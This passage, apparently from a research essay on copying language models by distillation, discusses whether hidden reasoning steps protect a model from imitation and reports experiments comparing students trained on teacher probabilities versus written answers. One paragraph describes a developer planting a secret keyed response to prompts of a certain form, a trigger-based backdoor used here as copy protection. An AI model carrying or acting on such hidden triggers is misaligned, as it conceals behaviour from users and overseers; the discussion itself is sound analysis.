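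This argument about how models come about has a commercially important gap, because the developer may have trained the model on worked steps that customers never see. Long parities and the linear-threshold rules of Joshi and colleagues are easy to learn from examples that show the intermediate steps (for parities, the running parities), but apparently infeasible to learn without them. A model could therefore have learned something from its steps that no efficient copier can learn from its answers. Nobody has shown that this is true of a commercial model's hidden reasoning. The two experiments that found text so effective don't settle the question, because the students saw the teacher's written solutions.

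A developer could also plant a secret, for example by training the model to answer prompts of a certain form with a keyed function. The theorems would then apply to the model as a whole, and an efficient copier would fail on those prompts. But the copier could still learn to write code or solve equations as well as before, and its customers might never send a prompt of the protected form.

A copy can acquire a useful ability without closely matching the original model's distribution, as the experiment with the mathematics teacher illustrates. The student trained on all the teacher's probabilities for the questions ended up within 0.01 nats per token of the teacher on Wikipedia text and recovered 56.5% of the mathematical gain. The student trained on written answers was a worse copy by the measure that most of the theorems use, at 0.48 nats per token from the teacher on the same text, but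 it recovered 96.1% of the gain.
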